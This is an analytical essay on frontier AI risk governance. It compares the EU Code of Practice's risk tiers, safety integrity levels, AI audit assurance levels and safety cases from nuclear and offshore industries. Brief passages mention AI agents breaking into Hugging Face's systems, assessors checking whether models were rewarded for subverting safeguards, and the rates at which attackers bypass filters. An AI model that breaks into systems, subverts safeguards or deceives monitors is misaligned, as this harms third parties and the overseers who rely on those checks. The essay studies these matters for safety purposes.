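The drafters received 427 submissions before they began writing, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The changes they attributed to this feedback mostly gave companies more flexibility. Respondents said risk tiers were not appropriate for some risks, so the drafters made tiers optional for those risks. Others pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so the drafters limited the forecasting requirement to when models would gain dangerous capabilities.

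*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues from the providers' side that the March draft was too complex and prescriptive. It asks the drafters to make outside assessment voluntary, remove manipulation from the list of mandatory risks, and drop the reporting of near misses. It does not ask for changes to the risk tiers, presumably because the draft already let companies define them largely as they liked.

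Manipulation stayed on the list, and near misses stayed in a reduced role. Companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk can trigger a review of the company's framework.

The model-sharing company Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act*, welcomed the March measure on acceptance criteria because it would make release decisions more transparent, but criticised the choice of some of the mandatory risks. Küsters, writing for the German think tank cep in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, was harsher, arguing that the draft largely wrote the current practices of big American companies into the Code. He had a point about risk tiers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using capability thresholds they had written themselves, and the final text required tiers to be based on capabilities. He also criticised the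 removal of the six-monthly reassessments required by the second draft, which the final text partly restored by requiring a review of each company's framework at least once a year.

The SaferAI framework, published between the second and third drafts, and Anderljung's own GovAI paper both favoured a limit set by regulators rather than by the companies.

The chairs did not explain in detail why they left the choice to providers, but they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. One constraint is fairly clear, since the Code is a way to comply with Article 55, which sets no limit, and a company could have complained that a numerical limit went beyond the Act. The Code was also voluntary, so a strict limit might have driven signatories away. Meta refused to sign even the final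 text, arguing that it went beyond the Act. Nobody had risk estimates good enough to compare with a numerical limit, either.

These are good reasons for not setting a probability but weaker ones for dropping the common scale, which would not have needed a probability. The drafters could have listed a few capabilities and required every signatory to treat them as unacceptable without safeguards, as the Berkeley researchers had proposed a few months earlier. The Code does contain one precise common standard, but it describes an attacker. Companies must protect their models against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These figures closely follow RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, so they come from AI research rather than an older industry.

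### Public criteria and the regulator

Most of the leading developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they have to publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or mitigate the risks. Outsiders may therefore never see the risk tiers a company uses to comply.

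Published company policies fit the Code unevenly. OpenAI's current framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical", which work much like tiers: a model at the first needs safeguards before release, and one at the second needs them during development. Anthropic, by contrast, largely gave up fixed capability levels in February 2026 because it had found them ambiguous in practice. The Code still requires measurable tiers for biological weapons and the other specified risks. Anthropic can satisfy both the Code and its own policy by keeping a separate framework for the AI Office, but its experience suggests that measurability will be the hardest requirement of Measure 4.1 to meet. A company can easily measure a test score, but the Code also requires it to justify its judgment about whether a particular score, such as 50%, marks the point where the risk stops being acceptable.

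The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and order a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

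Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still decide that a company's tiers are too lax. Guidance from its AI Office could restore some of what the drafters removed, because a recital in the final text requires signatories to interpret the Code in line with any such guidance. If the Office published what it considers an unacceptable cyber capability, a company with a much higher boundary would have to explain the difference.

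The AI Office needs people who can judge the tiers. With ten providers, four specified risks and three tiers for each, it would have 120 boundaries to examine, each with its own tests and justification. The chairs had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. They also wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the Code to be reviewed about every two years.

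## Safety integrity levels and graded assurance for AI

The EU Code of Practice lets a company decide where a risk tier begins. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems also use numbered levels, but they calculate the level a system needs from a previously agreed tolerable risk. These safety integrity levels (SILs) come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Refineries and chemical plants use their own version, IEC 61511. Several proposals for AI also have graded levels, and some cite SILs.

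### What a level promises

A safety function is one defined job that keeps a plant or machine safe, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target probability that the function will fail dangerously (*Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, 2016). It applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, but not to the rest of the plant.

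For a function that rarely has to act, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function will fail when the plant needs it. The risk-reduction factor is 1 divided by that probability.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk-reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
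| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Khlaaf and Myers West reprint the ranges for failure on demand as an example of a measurable risk threshold.

The hourly ranges apply to functions that have to act more than once a year, or that act continuously, as railway signalling does. The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails once in 100 demands would fail once in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is close to the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 on both scales.

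### From a tolerated risk to a level

Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling once every five years and, without protection, would explode each time. The unprotected explosion frequency is therefore 0.2 a year. Before designing any new protection, the company has decided to tolerate no more than one such explosion in a million years.

The plant already has two protections. An alarm tells an operator to stop the feed, and the operator fails to do so one time in ten. A relief valve then releases the pressure, and fails one time in 100. The remaining frequency is:

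0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000

This is 200 times the tolerated frequency. The company therefore needs an automatic shutdown that fails no more than once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. With the same reactor and the same equipment, a different tolerated risk would have required a different level:

| Tolerated frequency of the explosion | Further reduction needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
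| 1 in 100,000 years | 20 times | SIL 1 |
| 1 in a million years | 200 times | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 10 million years | 2,000 times | SIL 3 |

Engineers then check their design against failure records. Suppose the shutdown valve sticks about once in 100 years, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is out of action 0.5% of the time (0.01 × 0.5). That is one failure in 200 demands, which uses up the whole allowance and leaves nothing for the sensor and the electronics. The company would have to test the valve more often or fit a second one.

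As with the aircraft's two hydraulic systems, the multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the new shutdown read the same temperature sensor, which gives a false reading one time in 100. When it does, the alarm doesn't sound and the shutdown doesn't act, leaving only the relief valve. This sequence alone produces an explosion once in 50,000 years (0.2 × 0.01 × 0.01), 20 times the tolerated frequency.

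### How the standard handles software

Engineers can't make the same calculation for software, for the reasons given in the aviation section. IEC 61508 classifies software failures as systematic, meaning that only a change to the design or the process that produced it can remove them. The standard does not require programmers to measure a failure rate.

IEC 61508 lists software development techniques and rates each one for each safety integrity level (SIL). Tests that run every branch of a program, for example, are "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the choice. Higher levels also require a more independent assessor. One independent person may assess a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 4 function requires an independent organisation.

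For software, SIL 3 mostly describes how carefully developers worked. One long-standing reservation about the system is that engineers have little evidence that SIL 3 methods produce programs that fail ten times less often than SIL 2 methods do. The system's defenders can reply that the level still depends on the hazard, so developers put the most effort into the functions that matter most.

According to *AI at work* (2021), the standard's table of techniques rates the use of AI to correct faults as "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at the three higher levels.

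### AI inside a safety function

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI needs a safety integrity level (SIL) if it performs a safety function. The hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so it gives the same level whether the system uses relays, an ordinary program or a neural network. Only the rules for assessing the technology inside may differ. On this view, a nursing robot that lifts patients or gives them medicine would need a SIL, while an assistance system that a person could always override normally wouldn't.

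The hard part is showing that a neural network meets the level. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railways, contrasts the hourly range for SIL 4 with the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and gives this shortfall as the reason why railways don't use AI to detect obstacles on the track. (It equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which fits only the strict end of the range. The loose end is about 11,400 years.)

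The conclusion is sound, but accuracy is measured per image and SIL targets are set per hour. A camera system that examines ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 mistakes an hour, while SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, because a train does not hit an obstacle that the system misses in one image and recognises in the next. To measure the gap, engineers would need to know how often mistakes persist long enough to cause a collision. They would also need to know how the model behaves in conditions unlike its training data, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) links SILs to that kind of testing.

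Ordinary software methods still apply to the code around a model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) cites a case in which an invalid number in the supporting code caused uncontrolled acceleration. Checks on this code don't cover what the model learned, so the paper argues that verification must also cover where the data came from and how it was handled.

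### The technical report on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), borrows explicitly from IEC 61508. It takes most of its definitions from that standard, and one annex examines how the standard's software requirements apply to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

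TR 5469 sorts AI by usage level, which describes the AI's role, and by class, which describes how well existing safety methods fit the technology. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, at level B people use it only to develop that system, and at level C it can affect the safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, engineers have separated the AI so thoroughly that it can't affect the function.

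| | Class I: existing standards are enough | Class II: existing standards need additions | Class III: no adequate method known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage levels A to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and extra requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| Usage level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

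A class differs from a SIL because it has no failure rate and doesn't depend on how bad an accident would be. A company would still derive the SIL from the hazard, then use the class to tell whether there is a known way to show that the AI meets that SIL. The report also calls for the evidence for an AI component to fit a general rule for accepting risk, such as ALARP or the French railway principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

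TR 5469 weakens that link by basing tolerable risk on "the current state of the art", whereas the standards bodies' Guide 51 bases it on the current values of society. Under TR 5469's wording, a risk could become tolerable because nobody yet knows how to reduce it.

The report's most practical advice is to avoid relying on the AI. If an AI system sets a reactor's temperature to get the best yield, a simple conventional device can cut the heating if the temperature passes a fixed limit. The company then assigns the SIL to that device, and the AI needs none. However, a narrow limit can cancel the benefit of using AI. A human supervisor is a less certain substitute. In the report's example, a driver takes over from an autonomous car because it seems too cautious, unaware of black ice on the road. This is a good reason to doubt that a human override removes the need for a SIL.

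A chatbot has no equivalent of the temperature limit, because no simple device can measure whether an answer helps someone make a weapon. The report also covers equipment failure and excludes the control of malicious action. It is therefore useful for AI in factories, vehicles and power stations, but it doesn't cover most of the misuse that frontier AI thresholds address.

### AI Assurance Levels

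*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade outside experts' audits of frontier AI companies. The AALs look more like SILs but are less closely related to them.

| Level | Length of audit and access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
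| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of | Several million dollars a year |

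Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they did not yet consider the two highest levels feasible.

They explain the scale by comparing it to accounting, where reviewers give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and they compare the top level to the verification of arms control treaties. They mention that nuclear power and aviation also use "reasonable assurance", but they don't use SILs to explain the scale. They didn't take the name from aviation either, and learned only after writing most of the paper that somebody had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a different meaning in work on aircraft.

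They cite one source from the process industries, a 2006 British paper on judging gross disproportion at major chemical sites. They use it to support the point that a more thorough audit may cost more than the extra confidence is worth, and they take from it the principle of weighing cost against benefit, but not its figures.

An AAL describes how much to trust an audit's conclusion, whether favorable or not. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A SIL 4 function, by contrast, must reduce risk by a factor of at least 10,000. The numbering makes it easy to misread "AAL-4" as "very safe", which would be a serious mistake.

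The two kinds of level could work together, though. Suppose a company claims that a safeguard fails one time in 100, and there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the safeguard really fails half the time. The expected failure rate is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

That is about six times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the claim is false. If a deeper audit cut that chance to 1%, the expected rate would fall to about 0.015. Improving the safeguard itself would lower the expected rate much less.

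The clearest structural similarity is that the audit proposal, like IEC 61508, requires more independence at higher levels. At AAL-1, a single organisation can do the audit with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures, while at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues support this with the case of Boeing, which had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

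### A SIL for an AI safeguard

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) comes closest to proposing SILs for frontier AI. It cites the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) in the car industry's ISO 26262 standard and suggests that equivalent standards for AI safety cases "could be an impactful research direction". It offers no ranges or targets, acknowledges the reservations about SILs, and predicts that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to AI. It also describes the levels that AI companies already use as a potential analogue, including Anthropic's ASLs, which derive from biosafety despite the similar acronym.

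Carmakers assign a hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) by rating how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous driving situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. A table in the standard, ISO 26262, converts the three ratings into a level from A to D. This method would appeal to AI developers because it avoids calculating a tolerated frequency for every hazard. But the table still reflects a judgement about tolerable risk, made by the international committee that wrote it. An AI company that wrote its own table would be deciding for everyone how much risk is tolerable.

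The arithmetic of SILs is easy to apply to AI. In the GovAI section's worked example, the safeguards on the more capable model had to reduce the added risk by a factor of ten, the minimum for SIL 1. SaferAI's paired thresholds use similar reasoning without fixed levels. It is harder to give the result the same meaning it has in a chemical plant.

As with the aviation target, the rating depends heavily on the unit, which here is the demand. A demand on a reactor's shutdown system is one loss of cooling, but a demand on a filter that blocks dangerous requests could be one request or one attacker. If the filter misses one request in 100 and an attacker tries 100 different requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. A filter that looks like SIL 1 or 2 per request would therefore fail against most such attackers. A filter that misses one request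 in 10,000 would qualify as SIL 3 per demand, but if it faced 1,000 dangerous requests a day, it would let one through every ten days on average. That is about 400 times the highest hourly failure rate that SIL 1 allows. Few of those misses would lead to a catastrophe, so a drafter would also have to decide which ones count as dangerous failures.

**Independent safeguards.** A company could count its model's trained refusals, a filter on answers and the monitoring of accounts as three protections, as the plant counts its operator and relief valve, but they may not fail independently. TR 5469 notes that inputs designed to fool one AI model often fool others with a different design. It recommends making duplicate systems differ from each other, including by using separate teams, training data and labelling rules. Conventional checks, such as verifying a customer's identity, are more likely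 to fail independently of the model. Refusals are hard to count as a separate protection because they are part of the model they are supposed to restrain.

**Failure data under deliberate attack.** Records of stuck valves predict future stuck valves because valves do not learn. For AI safeguards, the nearest equivalent is a series of attempts by skilled testers. Using the statistical rule from the Paris section, a run of failed attempts supports each level with 95% confidence as follows, if each attempt is a full campaign that takes one tester 40 hours:

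| Level, per campaign | Campaigns needed without one success | Tester time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | About 7 months |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 6 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 60 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 600 years |

A large company could afford the testing in the first two rows, since a team of 24 could complete the 300 campaigns in three months. SIL 3 would be very expensive, and SIL 4 is infeasible by this method. This is still less discouraging than the aviation target, for which no amount of testing would be enough. But the results apply only to attackers like the testers. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems. Easy break-ins show that the defences are weak, but a hostile state might still succeed where the experts fail. A newly published attack method could also suddenly raise the failure rate, and many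 of the tests would have to be repeated for a new version of the model.

### Grades with and without a target

Graded levels are useful because they let people concentrate effort where the stakes are highest. Requiring a several-million-dollar audit of every developer would waste money on low-risk systems, while a three-week audit of the most capable systems would miss too much. Levels also show how much uncertainty remains. An investor or regulator who knows that an audit was AAL-1 knows that the auditors took most of the company's statements at face value. Similarly, under TR 5469 a manufacturer can use a neural network immediately where it can't affect safety, and wait for better methods before using it where it can.

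Critics can object that an assurance level only looks like engineering if it has no measured reduction in risk behind it. A four-step scale looks precise, and companies may work towards the label. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its auditor earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for consulting.

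The objection is too strong if it requires a measured failure rate, because SILs for software don't have one either. A fairer question is where the level came from. Even for software, somebody first set a tolerated risk, subtracted what the other protections achieve and found the gap. A level for safeguards needs that step, whereas AALs don't, because they grade evidence and make no claim about how much risk a safeguard removes. Without a tolerated frequency, the company in the example could have called for SIL 1, 2 or 3 on the same reactor, and nobody could have shown it was wrong.

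## Safety cases from nuclear power and offshore oil

In Britain, the operator of a dangerous plant has to produce a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that its safeguards reach their required levels and that those levels are high enough for the hazard. AI researchers took up the term in 2024, and OpenAI now uses it for the training of its most capable models. Critics say that AI companies use the term without adopting the limit that a safety case has to meet.

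### From reactor licences to Piper Alpha

British regulators formally introduced the safety case for nuclear sites in 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recounts. A nuclear site licence now requires the operator to justify the plant's safety at every stage from design to decommissioning. The operator also uses the case to work out operating rules, such as the highest temperature the coolant may reach. These limits follow from an existing safety standard, and the operator does not use the case to decide how much risk people living nearby should bear.

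The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform, which was run by Occidental, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Gas liquids leaked and exploded. The fire burst a pipeline that brought gas from a neighbouring platform. Most of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land, and many of them died there from the smoke. In all, 167 people died and 61 survived.

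Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He found that government inspections of the platform had been superficial, and that detailed rules had encouraged operators to comply with each requirement instead of thinking about what could go wrong. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and that HSE take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

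### The temporary refuge

Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, nobody could operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. The operator had to show that its management system was adequate, that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable (the ALARP duty). The operator then had to follow the procedures in the case and revise it at least every three years.

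Because of what had happened in Piper Alpha's accommodation block, the regulations also required each installation to have a temporary refuge, where the crew could shelter from fire and smoke while they prepared to leave. The operator had to state how long the refuge would last and support its claims with a quantitative risk assessment. Under HSE's guidance, accidents should not destroy the refuge's protection within that time more often than about once in 1,000 years.

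An invented platform shows how the argument runs:

| Accident | Frequency per year | Chance that it defeats the refuge | Refuge lost, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on a gas pipeline | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.0003 |
| Fire in the processing area | 1 in 200 | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Blowout of a well | 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 0.0004 |

The total is 0.0012 a year, a fifth above the limit of 0.001. Suppose a seabed valve that cuts off the gas would lower the 30% to 3%. The total would fall to 0.00093, and the operator could argue that the refuge meets the limit. It would still have to consider further improvements under the ALARP duty. The operator could not instead raise the limit in its own safety case.

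The limit was only moderately strict. A platform exactly at it would have about a 2.5% chance of losing its refuge during 25 years of operation. HSE's later criterion for accidents that kill 50 people at an industrial site is one-fifth as high, though it covers deaths, and a crew may escape from a failing refuge. Still, HSE could compare every operator's calculation with the same figure.

### The Nimrod's paperwork

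A safety case can also fail to improve safety. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have caught the design flaws behind the fire. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left roughly 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and neither the ministry nor its independent adviser stopped the case.

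Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", to shift attention from proving that a system was safe to finding out how it might not be. The Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by safety specialists at York University. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues revived it for AI, suggesting that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That is historically correct, but it is a weak argument against having somebody write the opposing case, which would have helped the Nimrod's reviewers.

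### The first AI safety cases

Clymer and colleagues justified the method for AI partly by its use in six British industries. In October 2024, GovAI published a fuller proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Three of its five authors had also written GovAI's proposal on risk thresholds. The October paper names nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as industries that use safety cases, and takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. It traces the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s had discredited reliance on detailed design rules.

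In their process, a developer writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The developer has to explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why it set its capability thresholds where it did. Reporting that it followed the framework is not enough.

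Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a case might contain for a current model. Its four parts match those of the offshore case:

| Part | Offshore refuge | AI sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One platform with a known crew and layout | One model, open to anybody with a free online account |
| Objective | Refuge lost no more than about once in 1,000 years | Less than a 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people |
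| Argument | The listed accidents rarely outlast the refuge | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm |
| Evidence | Fire calculations and failure records | Capability tests, expert consultation, outside red-teaming and forecasts of later improvement |

Their objective is between five and 100 times stricter than the British HSE's criterion for industrial accidents when that criterion is extended to 1,000 deaths, depending on the slope used to extend it.

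It is hard to show from the evidence that a model meets the objective. On the assumptions of the GovAI section's worked example, a model would stay below 1 in 10 million only if it raised an attacker's chance of making a weapon by less than 0.005 of a percentage point. Even a gain 100 times larger would take a huge trial to detect. Capability tests could therefore support the claim that a model is nowhere near useful to an attacker, but not the claim that the risk is below 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case like it would be sufficient.

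They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Other critics had already warned that the method can give false assurance because good cases are hard to write and review.

### What the companies call a safety case

Britain's AI Safety Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Anthropic adopted the institute's definition of a safety case that year, in sketches of what a case for its ASL-4 safeguards might include. The company thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, and wanted a clear, checkable argument whose conclusion would ideally be "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". It expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required an "affirmative case" about models that might pursue goals of their own.

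Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used the term differently. It listed "safety cases with red-team validation" among its mitigations and described a robustness target "set based on a safety case", taking into account the dangerous capability and the setting in which people would use the model.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anybody continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally, it wrote, this documentation would amount to a safety case. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Accounts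 of the paper sometimes overstate its position, which calls for documentation now and safety cases only as a goal.

Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and drafts a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team has to respond. Research leadership, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a problem emerges that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

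The dissent does much of what Haddon-Cave wanted from a risk case. But the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, while offshore operators need a regulator's acceptance. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He particularly worried about relying on a list of known risks.

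By 18 November OpenAI said it had moved from planning safety cases to using them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the processes the company has introduced, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors could detect reasoning about subversion. A safety case consists of claims like these, each with its own evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.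 Apollo may publish its findings, but unlike HSE it can't stop the work.

### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute published the most thorough criticism of this borrowing in April 2025, before OpenAI's guidelines. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the terms of safety engineering but change what those terms refer to. Their main concern is the military use of AI. An officer approving a system may see the term "safety case", assume that the system meets established defence standards, and approve it with only "a veneer of safety".

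They first argue that a safety case has to show that a system meets a risk limit, and that society has not agreed on one for AI. Under Starr's rule that technologists should not choose the limit, AI companies are wrong to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

They also use Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each, because each further day harms that person more. On a societal scale, only the total number of days counts. Starr associated the societal scale with autocracies and military organisations, and thought that democracies mixed the two. Khlaaf and Myers West see the societal scale in the argument that America must accept the dangers of rapid AI adoption to stay ahead of China.

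This is the weakest part of their case. An appeal to an arms race does trade the safety of particular people for a collective benefit, but limits on societal risk in the modern sense (accidents that kill many people at once) are common in democracies. HSE and Dutch regulators both use them, so a company's focus on mass-casualty events is not evidence of autocratic values.

Their criticism of Google DeepMind's wording is stronger. They argue that a safety case should not produce "targets" because it is meant to show that a system meets them. They also argue that a safety case is not a mitigation. On the invented platform, the seabed valve is a mitigation, and the safety case is the calculation showing that the valve is enough. A developer that lists the safety case among its protections could mistakenly count a document as a layer of defence.

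Nuclear practice on targets is less clear-cut than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, however. Operators use safety cases to derive operating rules, and a required level of robustness against misuse could be a limit of the same kind. Google DeepMind's phrase would be defensible if the company had first stated how much risk the robustness had to prevent. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that this statement is missing, and without it the safety case has no basis for deriving the target.

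Their objection to capability tests concerns what a safety case should contain. Engineers begin a safety case with hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if a flow were too high, too low or absent. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences. Either method might have led somebody on Piper Alpha to ask what would happen if the night shift started a pump that had no relief valve.

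AI companies instead test whether a model can do something dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West object that these tests examine what a system can do or might intend, not how it could cause harm by failing in a particular use. They point to the use of AI to translate intercepted messages in Gaza, even though such models are often inaccurate in Arabic. A model could pass every test for biological and cyber weapons and still mistranslate a message that an army uses to choose a target. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in security means staging a realistic attack on an organisation but in AI has come to mean trying to provoke harmful answers from a model.

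The companies' claims that models won't "undermine" safety measures or cause a "catastrophe" look vague next to the reprinted table of safety integrity levels (SILs). But the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because a SIL depends on a tolerated risk and, for software, does not require a measured failure rate. Traditional safety engineering would therefore not have produced a verified number for a language model, though it would have required a clearer statement of what the safeguard was for.

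### Adaptation and open-ended use

Nobody who uses safety cases for frontier AI appears to have replied to Khlaaf and Myers West directly. Their published positions contain two answers.

One defence is that those borrowing from older practice are adapting it and do not claim to match it. Buhl and colleagues called the methods early-stage, Anthropic offered "sketches", and OpenAI conceded that matching aviation would be difficult. This defence works better against the charge of deception than against the charge of vagueness. A reader of OpenAI's guidelines will know that its safety cases fall short of a reactor's, but an official who sees only the term "safety case" in a summary might not.

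*Clear, Compelling Arguments* examines the adaptation of safety cases to AI from within the safety profession. It supports their use by AI developers, but argues that the precedent from other industries justifies this only if developers also adopt some of those industries' methods. It finds that AI safety cases mostly justify a release with tests of the finished model. An aircraft, it argues, is fit to fly because engineers reduced its dangers throughout the design, not merely because it did not crash during testing. It recommends starting the case before training, with choices such as which biological data to leave out, and keeping it up to date until the developer retires the model. OpenAI's safety cases for training runs partly meet this criticism.

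Another objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use for a safety case to describe. Buhl and colleagues allow the "operational context" of an AI safety case to be a wide release in which people use the model however they like. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this, arguing that safety depends on context and that assessing "general" safety would be intractable. They point to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

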